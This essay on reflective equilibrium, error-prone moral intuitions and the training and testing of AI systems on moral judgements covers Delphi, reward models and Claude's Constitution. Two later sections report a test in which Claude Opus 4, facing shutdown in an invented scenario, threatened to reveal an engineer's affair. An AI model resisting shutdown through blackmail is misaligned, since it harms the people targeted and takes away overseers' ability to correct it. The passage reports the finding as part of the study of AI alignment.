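So far we have assumed that Ana's three mistakes would be independent. But all three misfits involve shoving someone, so an aversion to physical force could have produced them all. Suppose they have a single cause, which misleads Ana with probability 0.05. Then she is right about all three with probability 0.95 and wrong about all three with probability 0.05. Her judgements now favour the complicated principle by only 19 to 1 instead of 6,859 to 1, which leaves the simple principle about 5 times as probable as the complicated one. Asking her about ten more shoves would add almost no evidence, because the same aversion would affect those answers too.

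Beckstead compares this to a compass. If the needle swings at random around north, we can find north by averaging enough readings. But suppose someone takes one reading and resets the compass so that the needle swings around that direction instead. Averaging more readings will then bring us closer to that direction, not to north. The compass still gives some indication of where north is, but taking more readings won't make it more accurate.

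Overfitting is also harder to detect when mistakes share a cause. The student with the spring can expose a bad curve by measuring more weights. If Ana's mistakes were random, more judgements would expose a bad principle in the same way. But if an aversion to force misleads her, it will mislead her again, and a principle with an exception for shoving will predict her answer perfectly. Beckstead says that he wants to predict the true values, not the observations, and the principle that best predicts Ana's answers may be a poor guide to what is right.

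### Counterexamples that a good theory can survive

Philosophers sometimes argue that a theory can be no more plausible than its least plausible implication. Beckstead accepts this as a rule of probability but thinks it can mislead people, because support for a theory can also make its implications more plausible. Suppose a theory is 90% probable given everything else we know, and we then have an intuition against it from a source that is right 60% of the time. The odds on the theory fall from 9:1 to 6:1, so it is still about 86% probable.

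Beckstead has known philosophers to reject the doctrine of double effect mainly because of the loop case, and utilitarian theories of value mainly because they feel that no number of headaches could be worse than a death. He thinks one objection like this shouldn't convince anyone who already found the theory attractive. Several different kinds of counterexample are much stronger evidence against a theory, since a single bias is less likely to explain them all.

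He does allow that one counterexample can sometimes refute a theory. Average utilitarianism says that a population is better off if its average well-being is higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hell in which everyone suffers terribly, and a second with the same people plus many others who suffer slightly less. The theory implies that the second hell is better because its average is higher. People who like the theory were probably thinking of happy lives and hadn't noticed what it implies about miserable ones. We are also very sure that adding miserable people makes things worse.

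Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a debate about knowledge. Most philosophers gave up the theory that knowledge is justified true belief because of Gettier cases, in which a justified belief is true only by luck. But utilitarians don't usually give up utilitarianism as soon as someone describes a case where it seems wrong. Weatherson thinks the moral philosophers' response is usually the sensible one.

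Weatherson thinks a theory that contradicts nearly all our intuitions is false, but one that contradicts a few may be correct if it does well in other ways. It should be simple, avoid arbitrary distinctions, and explain its subject using concepts that matter elsewhere. A counterexample counts less against a theory if the intuition behind it is weak, if the case is bizarre, or if we can explain why people are misled. He thinks it possible, though perhaps not likely, that the old theory that knowledge is justified true belief meets these criteria well enough to be correct.

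He also describes a better way to use counterexamples, which he credits to Peter Klein. Gettier cases may show that "justified true belief" groups together two quite different kinds of belief, those that are justified partly because they are true and those that are justified and true by coincidence. If so, the theory is less simple than it looked. A critic of "save the greater number" could likewise argue that the principle groups together rescuing people and using them. This would reduce the principle's initial advantage without requiring the critic to assume that Ana is never wrong.

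### Judgements firmer than any theory

Some philosophers think this approach trusts theories too much. *Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer 2008) quotes Ross's view that the main moral convictions of ordinary people are "knowledge from the start". Ross's contemporary H. A. Prichard thought moral philosophers go wrong when they look for further justification of such convictions. Bengson points out that philosophers are often very confident of a verdict even when they can't find independent support that would justify that much confidence. He thinks a clear intuition can be enough justification.

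The calculation can accommodate much of this. If we give the judgement that torturing a child for fun is wrong an error rate of one in a million, a theory that permits such torture would end up about 1,000 to 1 behind a rival that forbids it, even if it started 1,000 to 1 ahead. So a few judgements can be firmer than any theory we are likely to meet, even if none has an error rate of exactly zero. It is harder to decide how many judgements deserve such a low rate.

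Beckstead thinks that fewer moral judgements are reliable than most people suppose. People in the past were very confident about moral views that now appal us, and even a thinker as able as Aristotle endorsed slavery. People can also feel sure and be wrong about factual questions. In one study that Beckstead cites, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true figure, but the figure was outside the range about 46% of the time.

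This is good evidence against relying on confidence alone. But the argument from history uses the firm moral judgement that slavery is wrong as a premise, so it can't show that we should distrust all our firm judgements equally.

Huemer believes that all moral knowledge rests on intuition, but he would give less weight to the kinds of intuition most prone to bias than to the others. He expects the result to overturn a good deal of common-sense morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion that some of the intuitions we reject may be like optical illusions, which still look convincing after we know better. If Kagan is right, being unable to give up a conviction after trying to, as Ross was, is not much evidence that it is true.

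### Estimating error rates

One way to estimate an error rate is to see how often people contradict themselves. In the larger kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants did so up to 14% of the time on hard questions and up to 1% on easy ones. If each question has one right answer, their error rates must be at least that high on average. They could be much higher, because a person can give the same wrong answer every time.

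These figures suggest using different error rates for different judgements. Assuming independent errors, the odds favour the complicated principle by only about 2.3 to 1 if Ana's three misfits are hard cases with error rates of 0.14, but by about 9,700 to 1 if they are easy cases with rates of 0.01.

Disagreement can raise the estimated error rate further, as it does in the trolley cases. If the three hard questions had right answers, at least 28%, 37% and 47% of the responses were wrong. Someone who only wants to know what each participant values can't count disagreement as error.

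Debunking arguments can also give reasons to assume a higher error rate for a particular kind of judgement. Hanson looks for two signs that an intuition is unreliable: we would have had a different intuition if our history had gone a little differently, and the intuition favours us or our own group while we sincerely believe that it serves somebody else. He argues that our intuitions about health care show both signs, and that we should trust them less than other moral intuitions.

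None of these methods gives an exact error rate. When the aim is to learn someone's values, calling one of her reactions an error also requires an assumption about what she really values, because her behaviour alone can't show which reactions are errors and which reflect her values. It therefore makes sense to try a range of error rates and check whether the same principle fits best at each one.

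### Whether to expect simple principles

The starting odds of 100 to 1 are even harder to justify. Beckstead says they depend on background knowledge, on standards such as simplicity, and on hunches, and he doesn't try to say which hunches are reasonable.

We can sometimes justify giving a simple principle a higher initial probability by counting the alternatives. There are 1,140 ways to choose three exceptions from 20 cases. Suppose that, before hearing Ana's judgements, we think the right principle is equally likely to have no exceptions among these cases or exactly three, and we have no idea which three. The simple principle is then initially 1,140 times as probable as a principle with any particular set of three exceptions. But exceptions with an obvious theme, such as shoving people, should get a higher initial probability than an arbitrary three, because there are far fewer themes than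 combinations.

This argument is a reason not to add exceptions to a principle just to fit mistaken judgements. It doesn't show that the truth about morality is simple, and Beckstead notes that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin are deeply sceptical about valuing simplicity in moral philosophy. Weatherson considers the objection that philosophers who prefer short theories are only following their taste. He replies that words usually refer to categories whose members have something important in common, which is why we no longer call whales fish. But he allows that words such as "blue" and "coin" may not refer to such unified categories.

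A description of what a person values may have to be just as untidy. "Ana likes salty food" is a simple account of her tastes, but if she has refused olives for 20 years, we shouldn't dismiss her refusal as a mistake. Evolution, her upbringing and her friends have all influenced what she cares about, and we have no reason to expect her values to fit into one sentence. A simple description is still a good guess when we have only a few of her answers. As we get more, especially ones she stands by after reflection, we should be more willing to accept exceptions.

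Hanson says that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler the principles we will prefer, possibly even ones as simple as utilitarianism. So if Ana's values are complicated, a researcher who overestimates her error rate will discard some of them as mistakes.

### Acting before the conflict is settled

At odds of 1.6 to 1, the simple principle has a probability of about 61%, and a slightly lower error rate would make the complicated one more probable. Discarding either principle on that basis would be foolish. But someone may have to act before there is better evidence, without knowing which moral view is correct. This is called acting under moral uncertainty.

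One approach is to consider how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose wrongly refusing to shove a man would be 4 units bad, one for each extra death, and wrongly shoving him 10 units bad. The expected badness of refusing is 0.61 × 4, or about 2.4, and that of shoving him is 0.39 × 10, or 3.9. Refusing is better, even though the principle that recommends shoving him is more probable. If wrongly shoving him were only 5 units bad, shoving him would be better. The comparison requires putting the two moral views on one scale, and there is no agreed way to do that. In the moral parliament described earlier, delegates bargain instead, but somebody still has to choose the rules for bargaining.

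When intuitions conflict, we can sometimes compromise between them. Huemer describes a conflict between three common intuitions: it is seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to keep your clothes dry, it isn't seriously wrong to refuse to donate to famine relief, and how conspicuous someone's suffering is makes no difference to our duty to help. The philosopher Peter Unger argues that conspicuousness explains our different reactions to the child and the famine, so it is hard to keep all three intuitions. He and Singer give up the second. On Huemer's account, this implies that keeping most of one's wealth is morally comparable to murder. A sceptic might think this no more plausible than giving up one of the others, and refuse to choose.

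Even if we refuse to choose between the intuitions, we still have to decide what to do with our money, since keeping it is also a decision. A person who is unsure could give away a substantial part of her income. Singer and Unger would say that she gives too little, and others that she gives more than she has to, but she avoids the worst mistake on either view. The footbridge case allows no such compromise, because the only options are to push the man or not.

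Beckstead faces a conflict over gambles with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, we should sometimes give up a near-certain great good for a minute chance of something vastly better. If there is a limit, we may have to refuse extremely small risks even when the potential gains are enormous. He shows that the only way to avoid both results is to rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and so on until something is better than A. He suggests assuming a limit in some cases and no limit in others, depending on which gives plausible results, and defends this as the best we can do for now, not as the correct theory. This is a reasonable way to keep making decisions, but it relies on our sense of what is plausible, which he has already argued is less reliable than we think.

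## Training AI systems on moral judgements and testing the result

Suppose a developer asks 100 people about the footbridge case. Seventy say that pushing the man is wrong and thirty say that it's fine. She trains a language model on their answers in the usual way. The model gives each possible answer a probability, and training reduces a penalty for giving low probabilities to the answers people actually gave. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of p, its average penalty is

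−0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p).

This is lowest when p = 0.7. A model that has learned the answers perfectly therefore reproduces the survey result. So far, the judgements have served only as data about 100 people.

But users normally see an answer, not a probability. If the developer makes the model give its most probable answer, it will output "wrong" every time, and the thirty people who disagreed will have had no effect. She may regard this answer as a prediction of what most people would say, but someone who asks the model for advice, or writes a program that acts on its output, will treat it as true. The label then works as a premise, whatever she intended, and she has relied on an unstated bridge premise about majorities.

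### Delphi

The best-known system of this kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and described it again in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They took a language model that was already good at common-sense questions and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came from paid online workers, mostly educated white Americans.

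A user types in a short description and gets a short verdict. The verdict was "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" again for "killing a bear to please a child". Mowing the lawn late at night came out as rude, but okay if you live in the middle of nowhere.

Delphi matched the workers' labels on 92.8% of the judgements held out of its training. GPT-3 matched 60.2% and GPT-4 79.5% when given no examples. Those models are now several years old, and the comparison favours Delphi because it was trained on more than a million judgements from the same source. GPT-3 matched 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, so part of the gap was probably due to unfamiliarity with the task.

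Delphi did fairly well with surprisingly few judgements, reaching 86.9% with roughly 1,700, a thousandth of the training data. The underlying model had presumably learned a lot about what people approve of from its earlier training on text. The choice of examples also mattered. Training on a mixture of bare acts ("speaking") and acts in context ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7%, compared with 87.1% for bare acts alone, even though the mixed set was a seventh of the size.

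The public sent Delphi more than four million queries and soon found indefensible verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children "okay" but spending $15 billion "wasteful". Visitors could also get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts fairly easily. The website added a disclaimer within days and later required visitors to accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

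Some of Delphi's mistakes came from treating any excuse as a good one. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as admitting that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, and as saying that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light. Other mistakes came from the choice of people whose judgements the researchers collected. Delphi's answer about eating with the left hand in India was "it is normal", although many people there consider it unclean.

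If Delphi had also been 92.8% accurate on the public's queries, the workers would have disagreed with about 288,000 of its answers. Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious the errors are, because a wrong verdict on a loud conversation in a library counts as much as a wrong verdict on genocide.

### A prediction or a verdict

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better accuracy would not fix what is wrong with Delphi. They compare Delphi with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close. Averaging worked because the ox had one weight that could be measured. They argue that morality has no single answer that anyone can verify in this way, so an average of moral opinions only shows what a population thinks at one time. In parts of Europe, that might well include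 contempt for Roma people.

A moral realist would reject part of this because she thinks moral questions have right answers. She should still accept the practical conclusion, because without an independent way to measure those answers, she can't check whether the errors in people's judgements cancel out.

Talat and colleagues also deny that Delphi merely describes what people think. A system that outputs "it's wrong" ranks one act below others, which they consider normative in any context. They add that a description of many people's views should be expected to contain conflicting judgements, but a moral code that contained all of them would contradict itself, so a designer can't treat the same set of judgements as both.

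Jiang and colleagues say they designed Delphi to predict people's judgements, not to prescribe a "moral truth". They released the Norm Bank as a record of what particular participants thought, without necessarily endorsing those views. They also see an advantage in learning from examples, because researchers who write rules for a machine have to rely more on their own values, though they concede that they couldn't entirely avoid doing so themselves.

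Their wording has moved towards this defence. In 2021 they wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time", but in the journal version they describe the same figure as how often its predictions match the workers' labels. They still call the Norm Bank a "textbook", however, and say that AI systems need moral textbooks. The word implies that the judgements in the Norm Bank are right answers rather than a record of people's opinions.

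Delphi could have phrased its answers as "most of the American workers we asked would call this rude". That would have been just as accurate and would have answered the complaint that the system passes judgement, but it would not have changed what happens when a program uses the output. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose sentences for a story-writing system, which preferred the ones with the most favourable verdicts. In that use, no reader sees a caveat, and the workers' opinions decide how the story goes.

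The labels mix different kinds of objection. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is medical advice. Its verdict on drinking coffee was "you shouldn't" for both Mormons and pregnant women, though the first objection is religious and the second medical. A system that learns only thin words like "bad" and "shouldn't" cannot determine which kind of objection a worker had in mind.

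Talat and colleagues would rather machines did not make moral judgements. They think AI systems can be safe in the way a seat belt is, without any grasp of ethics, while people make the moral decisions and answer for them. This policy is sensible for many products but harder to apply to a system that acts by itself for hours. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that such a system has to be able to deal with some ethical problems as they arise, unless its designers can foresee them all.

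### Correcting the crowd

The researchers tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 sentences, most often when they were about poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%.

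Some of the errors may therefore have been descriptions of how poor people live. Poor people often can't exercise their rights, and a worker who denied that they "have" a right might have been complaining about that. But Jiang and colleagues assumed as a premise that everybody should have every right, rather than inferring it from the workers' judgements. This premise allowed them to call some of Delphi's predictions biased even though those predictions might have been accurate.

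The researchers used the same kind of premise to choose new questions for an improved version, Delphi+. They picked queries that Delphi had got wrong, many of them about race or about sacrificing people for some benefit, and paid crowd workers to judge those too. Disagreement with the human-rights sentences fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

A second repair adds explicit rules. Given "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", the program rephrases the description and splits it into parts. It collects Delphi's verdict on each part, along with verdicts from ten rules, such as "do not kill", based on a philosophical theory of common morality. It then links verdicts that contradict one another and searches for the overall verdict that breaks as few of these links as possible. "Achieve a greater good" is positive, but almost everything else in the description counts against the act.

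Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as Rawls's 1951 procedure carried out on a scale he could never have attempted, and the repairs as a step towards reflective equilibrium. Delphi fits Rawls's programme less well than this suggests. Rawls wanted judges who had looked carefully into the facts and heard from everyone concerned, which nobody can do with a six-word description. He also wanted a few principles that an ordinary person could understand and apply, whereas Delphi has 11 billion parameters. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) point out in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that a model trained on verdicts may not learn any consistent principles.

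### Training on raters' choices

Like Delphi, widely used chatbots have usually learned from human judgements. Brophy (2025) describes the standard method in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*. Developers train a separate reward model to predict how raters will rank possible answers, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

The dissenters fare much as they did in the footbridge example. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a typical reward model gives A a score about 0.4 higher, because log(0.6/0.4) is about 0.4. That gap is a fair summary of a divided group, but the next stage trains the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers, and the stronger this training is, the less the other 40% affect its answers.

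These choices are also less clearly moral than Delphi's labels. A rater choosing between two replies to a man who wants to leave his wife might prefer one because it is kinder, because it is shorter, or because the other has a spelling mistake. Unlike GenEth, which learned from ethicists' ratings of separate duties, the reward model is trained only on the rater's choice, with no record of the reason for it.

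In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) concludes that a system trained to please a group of raters is aligned with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice". Neuman thinks preferences are relevant evidence but can't be the final standard, since a discriminatory policy can be popular.

### Writing the guidance down

Developers can also state what they want in words. In Constitutional AI, as Brophy describes it, they write a list of principles, some from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The model uses these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers. Later, a model guided by the same principles compares answers, a job human raters do in the standard method.

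A written principle is openly a premise. Readers can quote it and argue with it, and they know who is responsible for it. Talat and colleagues complain that Delphi's answers sound like the public's view but aren't the view of anyone in particular. This complaint doesn't apply to a document with named authors. Developers still have to decide what to write, and they could ask the public, for example by building a moral graph, but they would then need a reason to act on the answers.

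In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a long document of this kind, *Claude's Constitution*, for its model Claude. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because they worry that rules fail in cases nobody foresaw. But they acknowledge that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get round, so they keep a few absolute prohibitions.

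They also worry that training a model to follow a rule may teach it more than the rule. If they trained the model always to recommend professional help when someone mentions their feelings, even when this wouldn't help, they fear that it might generalise to being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. If they are right that narrow training has such broad effects, a developer who trains a model on a thousand labelled verdicts can't assume that it learns only those verdicts.

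Askell and colleagues don't claim to know the moral truth. They take good values to mean care for others, combined with the practical wisdom to act on it, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". They want the model to act ethically even when this conflicts with the company's more specific guidelines, because they take such a conflict as a sign that the guidelines contain a mistake or didn't anticipate the situation. They expect parts of their current thinking to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect", and they intend to revise the document.

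Anthropic limits how far the model may follow its own moral judgement by ranking safety above ethics. Safety here means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems, and it takes priority even if the model is confident that its reasoning is right. Anthropic says it is not asking for blind obedience, even to itself. The model may disagree, but it may not undermine a legitimate attempt to stop it.

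The argument for having models accept correction depends on how often training goes wrong. Training is imperfect, so a model could end up with harmful values without anyone intending it. That model might be just as confident as one with good values, and at present nobody can reliably tell the two apart from outside. If both accept correction, people can repair the bad one. The drawback is that a model that was right about a moral question would also defer to people who were wrong about it. Askell and colleagues accept this drawback for the current period, and they think a good person in the model's position would too.

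### Alignment as reflective equilibrium

Brophy thinks developers have nearly reinvented wide reflective equilibrium without meaning to. The text that a model first learns from is like a person's raw intuitions, full of contradictions and prejudice. Carefully chosen examples and raters' rankings are like considered judgements, because somebody has filtered them. The model's resulting habits correspond to principles, and the constitution, ethical theories and knowledge about bias correspond to background theories.

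On this view, people who try to provoke a model into bad behaviour are looking for counterexamples. Brophy describes a May 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned, in an invented scenario, that it would soon be shut down. In some runs, it threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. The model had seemed harmless in ordinary use, but the test showed that its habits didn't fit the principles its developers had tried to teach it.

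In a reflective equilibrium, a judgement about a case can overturn a principle. Brophy objects that constitutions have tended to stay fixed, so developers correct the model to fit the principles but hardly ever revise the principles. He proposes measuring how often a model's verdicts contradict its principles, and having people reconsider the principles when the contradictions persist. *Claude's Constitution* has since said that it will be revised. This is a step towards his proposal, but he wants a regular procedure in which hard cases force the revision.

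Brophy acknowledges that the comparison fails in two ways. He says the model doesn't reflect on anything or endorse its principles, so any equilibrium belongs to the designers. The designers also mostly want safe behaviour, sometimes to avoid a scandal, whereas a philosopher looking for equilibrium wants justified beliefs.

A constitution that developers wrote to express their own moral views can't give those views independent support. Brophy lists the constitution among both the principles and the background theories, and this double counting makes the system look better supported than it is. A coherence score would have the same weakness, since a model with thoroughly consistent prejudices would score very well.

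### Agreement that training produces

Anyone who asks several chatbots about a controversial subject will probably get calm answers that acknowledge every side and recommend compromise. Neuman suspects that this is often because developers have rewarded that way of writing, not because the models have found common ground. He calls the result "alignment-induced consensus" and warns that one moderate answer can hide the fact that people fall into several camps with incompatible values.

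Neuman is more hopeful about language models than this suggests. A model has no class, race or family of its own, but it has learned from the writings of many people who do. He asks whether it might therefore reach the impartiality that Rawls wanted from the veil of ignorance, by taking in everyone's point of view instead of hiding each person's own.

A model might also only sound impartial, and Neuman lists ways this could happen. It might be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the outlook of the educated English speakers who wrote much of that text, or using the language of fairness because raters liked it. Any of these could produce the same paragraph about the importance of helping the poor.

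He suggests telling them apart by comparing a model before and after the later stages of training. If the universal language appears only afterwards, the later training probably caused it. He doesn't think the earlier version would reveal the model's true morality, since somebody chose its training text too. The paper reports no results from these comparisons, so for now it gives reasons to suspect the consensus but no evidence that it is false.

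### Matching the labels

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. Three quarters of them compare the model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowdworkers or experts. Jiang and colleagues obtained their 92.8% figure this way.

Testing a model against a group's moral judgements can show that it predicts those judgements, but not that they are good. The test may also give a lower score to a model that improves on them. Suppose that one label in ten expresses a prejudice that all the labellers share, and the other labels are correct. A model that has learned the prejudice can score 100%, while a model that judges every case correctly scores 90%.

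Snoswell and colleagues think there may be no single correct answer where reasonable people disagree. They would prefer to ask whether a verdict falls within the range that reasonable people could accept, but only 10 of the 69 papers do so. Deciding what is reasonable is also a moral judgement, but a less demanding one, since people who disagree about the footbridge case may still agree that "push him, because he is fat" is a terrible answer.

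Another risk is that newer models may have been trained on the test cases and their answers. All but three of the papers use fixed sets of cases, many of which are publicly available online.

### Approval by readers

A different way to test a model is to have people judge its answers. In the Moral Turing Test, which Brophy discusses, judges read moral verdicts and reasons from a model and from a person, then try to tell which is which or say which they prefer.

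Brophy considers passing such a test necessary but not sufficient. The test shows that the model can imitate good moral advice but ignores how the model arrived at it. He also asks whose morality the judges should represent. A more basic difficulty arises if developers have trained the model on raters' approval, because a test of approval then checks little more than whether the training worked.

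Readers may also be responding to the prose. To test this, researchers could have the model write equally polished defences of opposite verdicts and show each to a different group. If both groups were impressed, their approval would be evidence of the quality of the writing and very little evidence for the verdict.

Nearly half of the papers in the survey ask models for their reasons, but this helps less than one might hope. According to Brophy, a model may produce its explanation after the fact, with no connection to how it reached the verdict. The same suspicion arose about philosophers, and in both cases a reader can still check the argument herself.

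### Consistency

About two fifths of the papers test whether a model gives the same verdict when researchers repeat a question or change its wording. As with people, contradictory verdicts can reveal a mistake even when researchers have no correct answers to compare them with.

The researchers still have to decide which changes in wording should affect a model's answers. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" altered Delphi's answers, and arguably should have altered some of them. Neuman suggests using invented groups. A researcher describes a society of Orins and Taves, gives each group an income and a level of health, and asks the model to choose between two policies. She then replaces the invented names with real ones, such as Christians and Muslims, changing nothing else. If the model's choice changes, the model was responding to the names.

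Passing this test would not show which principle the model follows. Suppose a society has 90 Orins and 10 Taves. The first of two policies gives each Orin 10 units of welfare and each Tave 2, and the second gives each Orin 8 and each Tave 5. Someone who wants the highest average will choose the first, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, compared with 7.7 for the second. Someone who gives priority to the worst off, as Rawls did, will choose the second. Both could ignore the groups' names. A model that condemned everything would also be perfectly consistent.

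### Noticing that there is a moral question

Almost all of the tests in the survey select the morally relevant details for the model. A typical question describes a dilemma in a few sentences and leaves out whatever is irrelevant. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper in which a model had to pick out the morally important details from a raw stream of information, and only three that tested whether a model could recognise that it needed to know more before judging.

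This is a serious gap for systems that act on their own. An assistant booking a delivery may come across a message showing that the driver has been awake for 20 hours. Nobody will ask it whether exhausted people should drive, so it would need to notice the message among hundreds of others and see why it matters. A high score on questions about tired drivers wouldn't show that it could do this.

A model that notices a moral problem and gives the right verdict may still not act on it. Snoswell and colleagues report that understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict good behaviour in language models. Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in testing, could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong.

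### Starting from the judgements of the past

None of these tests shows whether a method could correct the mistakes in the judgements it starts from. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief almost nobody could escape in one age may seem absurd in the next. They think societies change such beliefs through argument and dissent, and that a model fitted to existing judgements cuts this process short.

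Researchers could test this by applying a training method only to texts written before, say, 1750, and checking the resulting system's judgements about slavery. If the method reproduces the most common verdict, the system would judge slavery acceptable wherever most writers did. A method that detects conflicts between judgements and principles might do better, because some people already objected to slavery, and its defenders had principles about liberty that they didn't apply to everyone.

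This test, like checking who was right early about slavery, works only for questions that researchers believe they have already answered. Researchers also know in advance what result they want and could adjust the method until they got it, so they should develop the method on one period and test it on another.

The questions should also include some that most people in 1750 would have answered correctly, such as whether parents should feed their children. Otherwise, a system could pass the test by rejecting whatever most people believed, since that would give the right answer on slavery.
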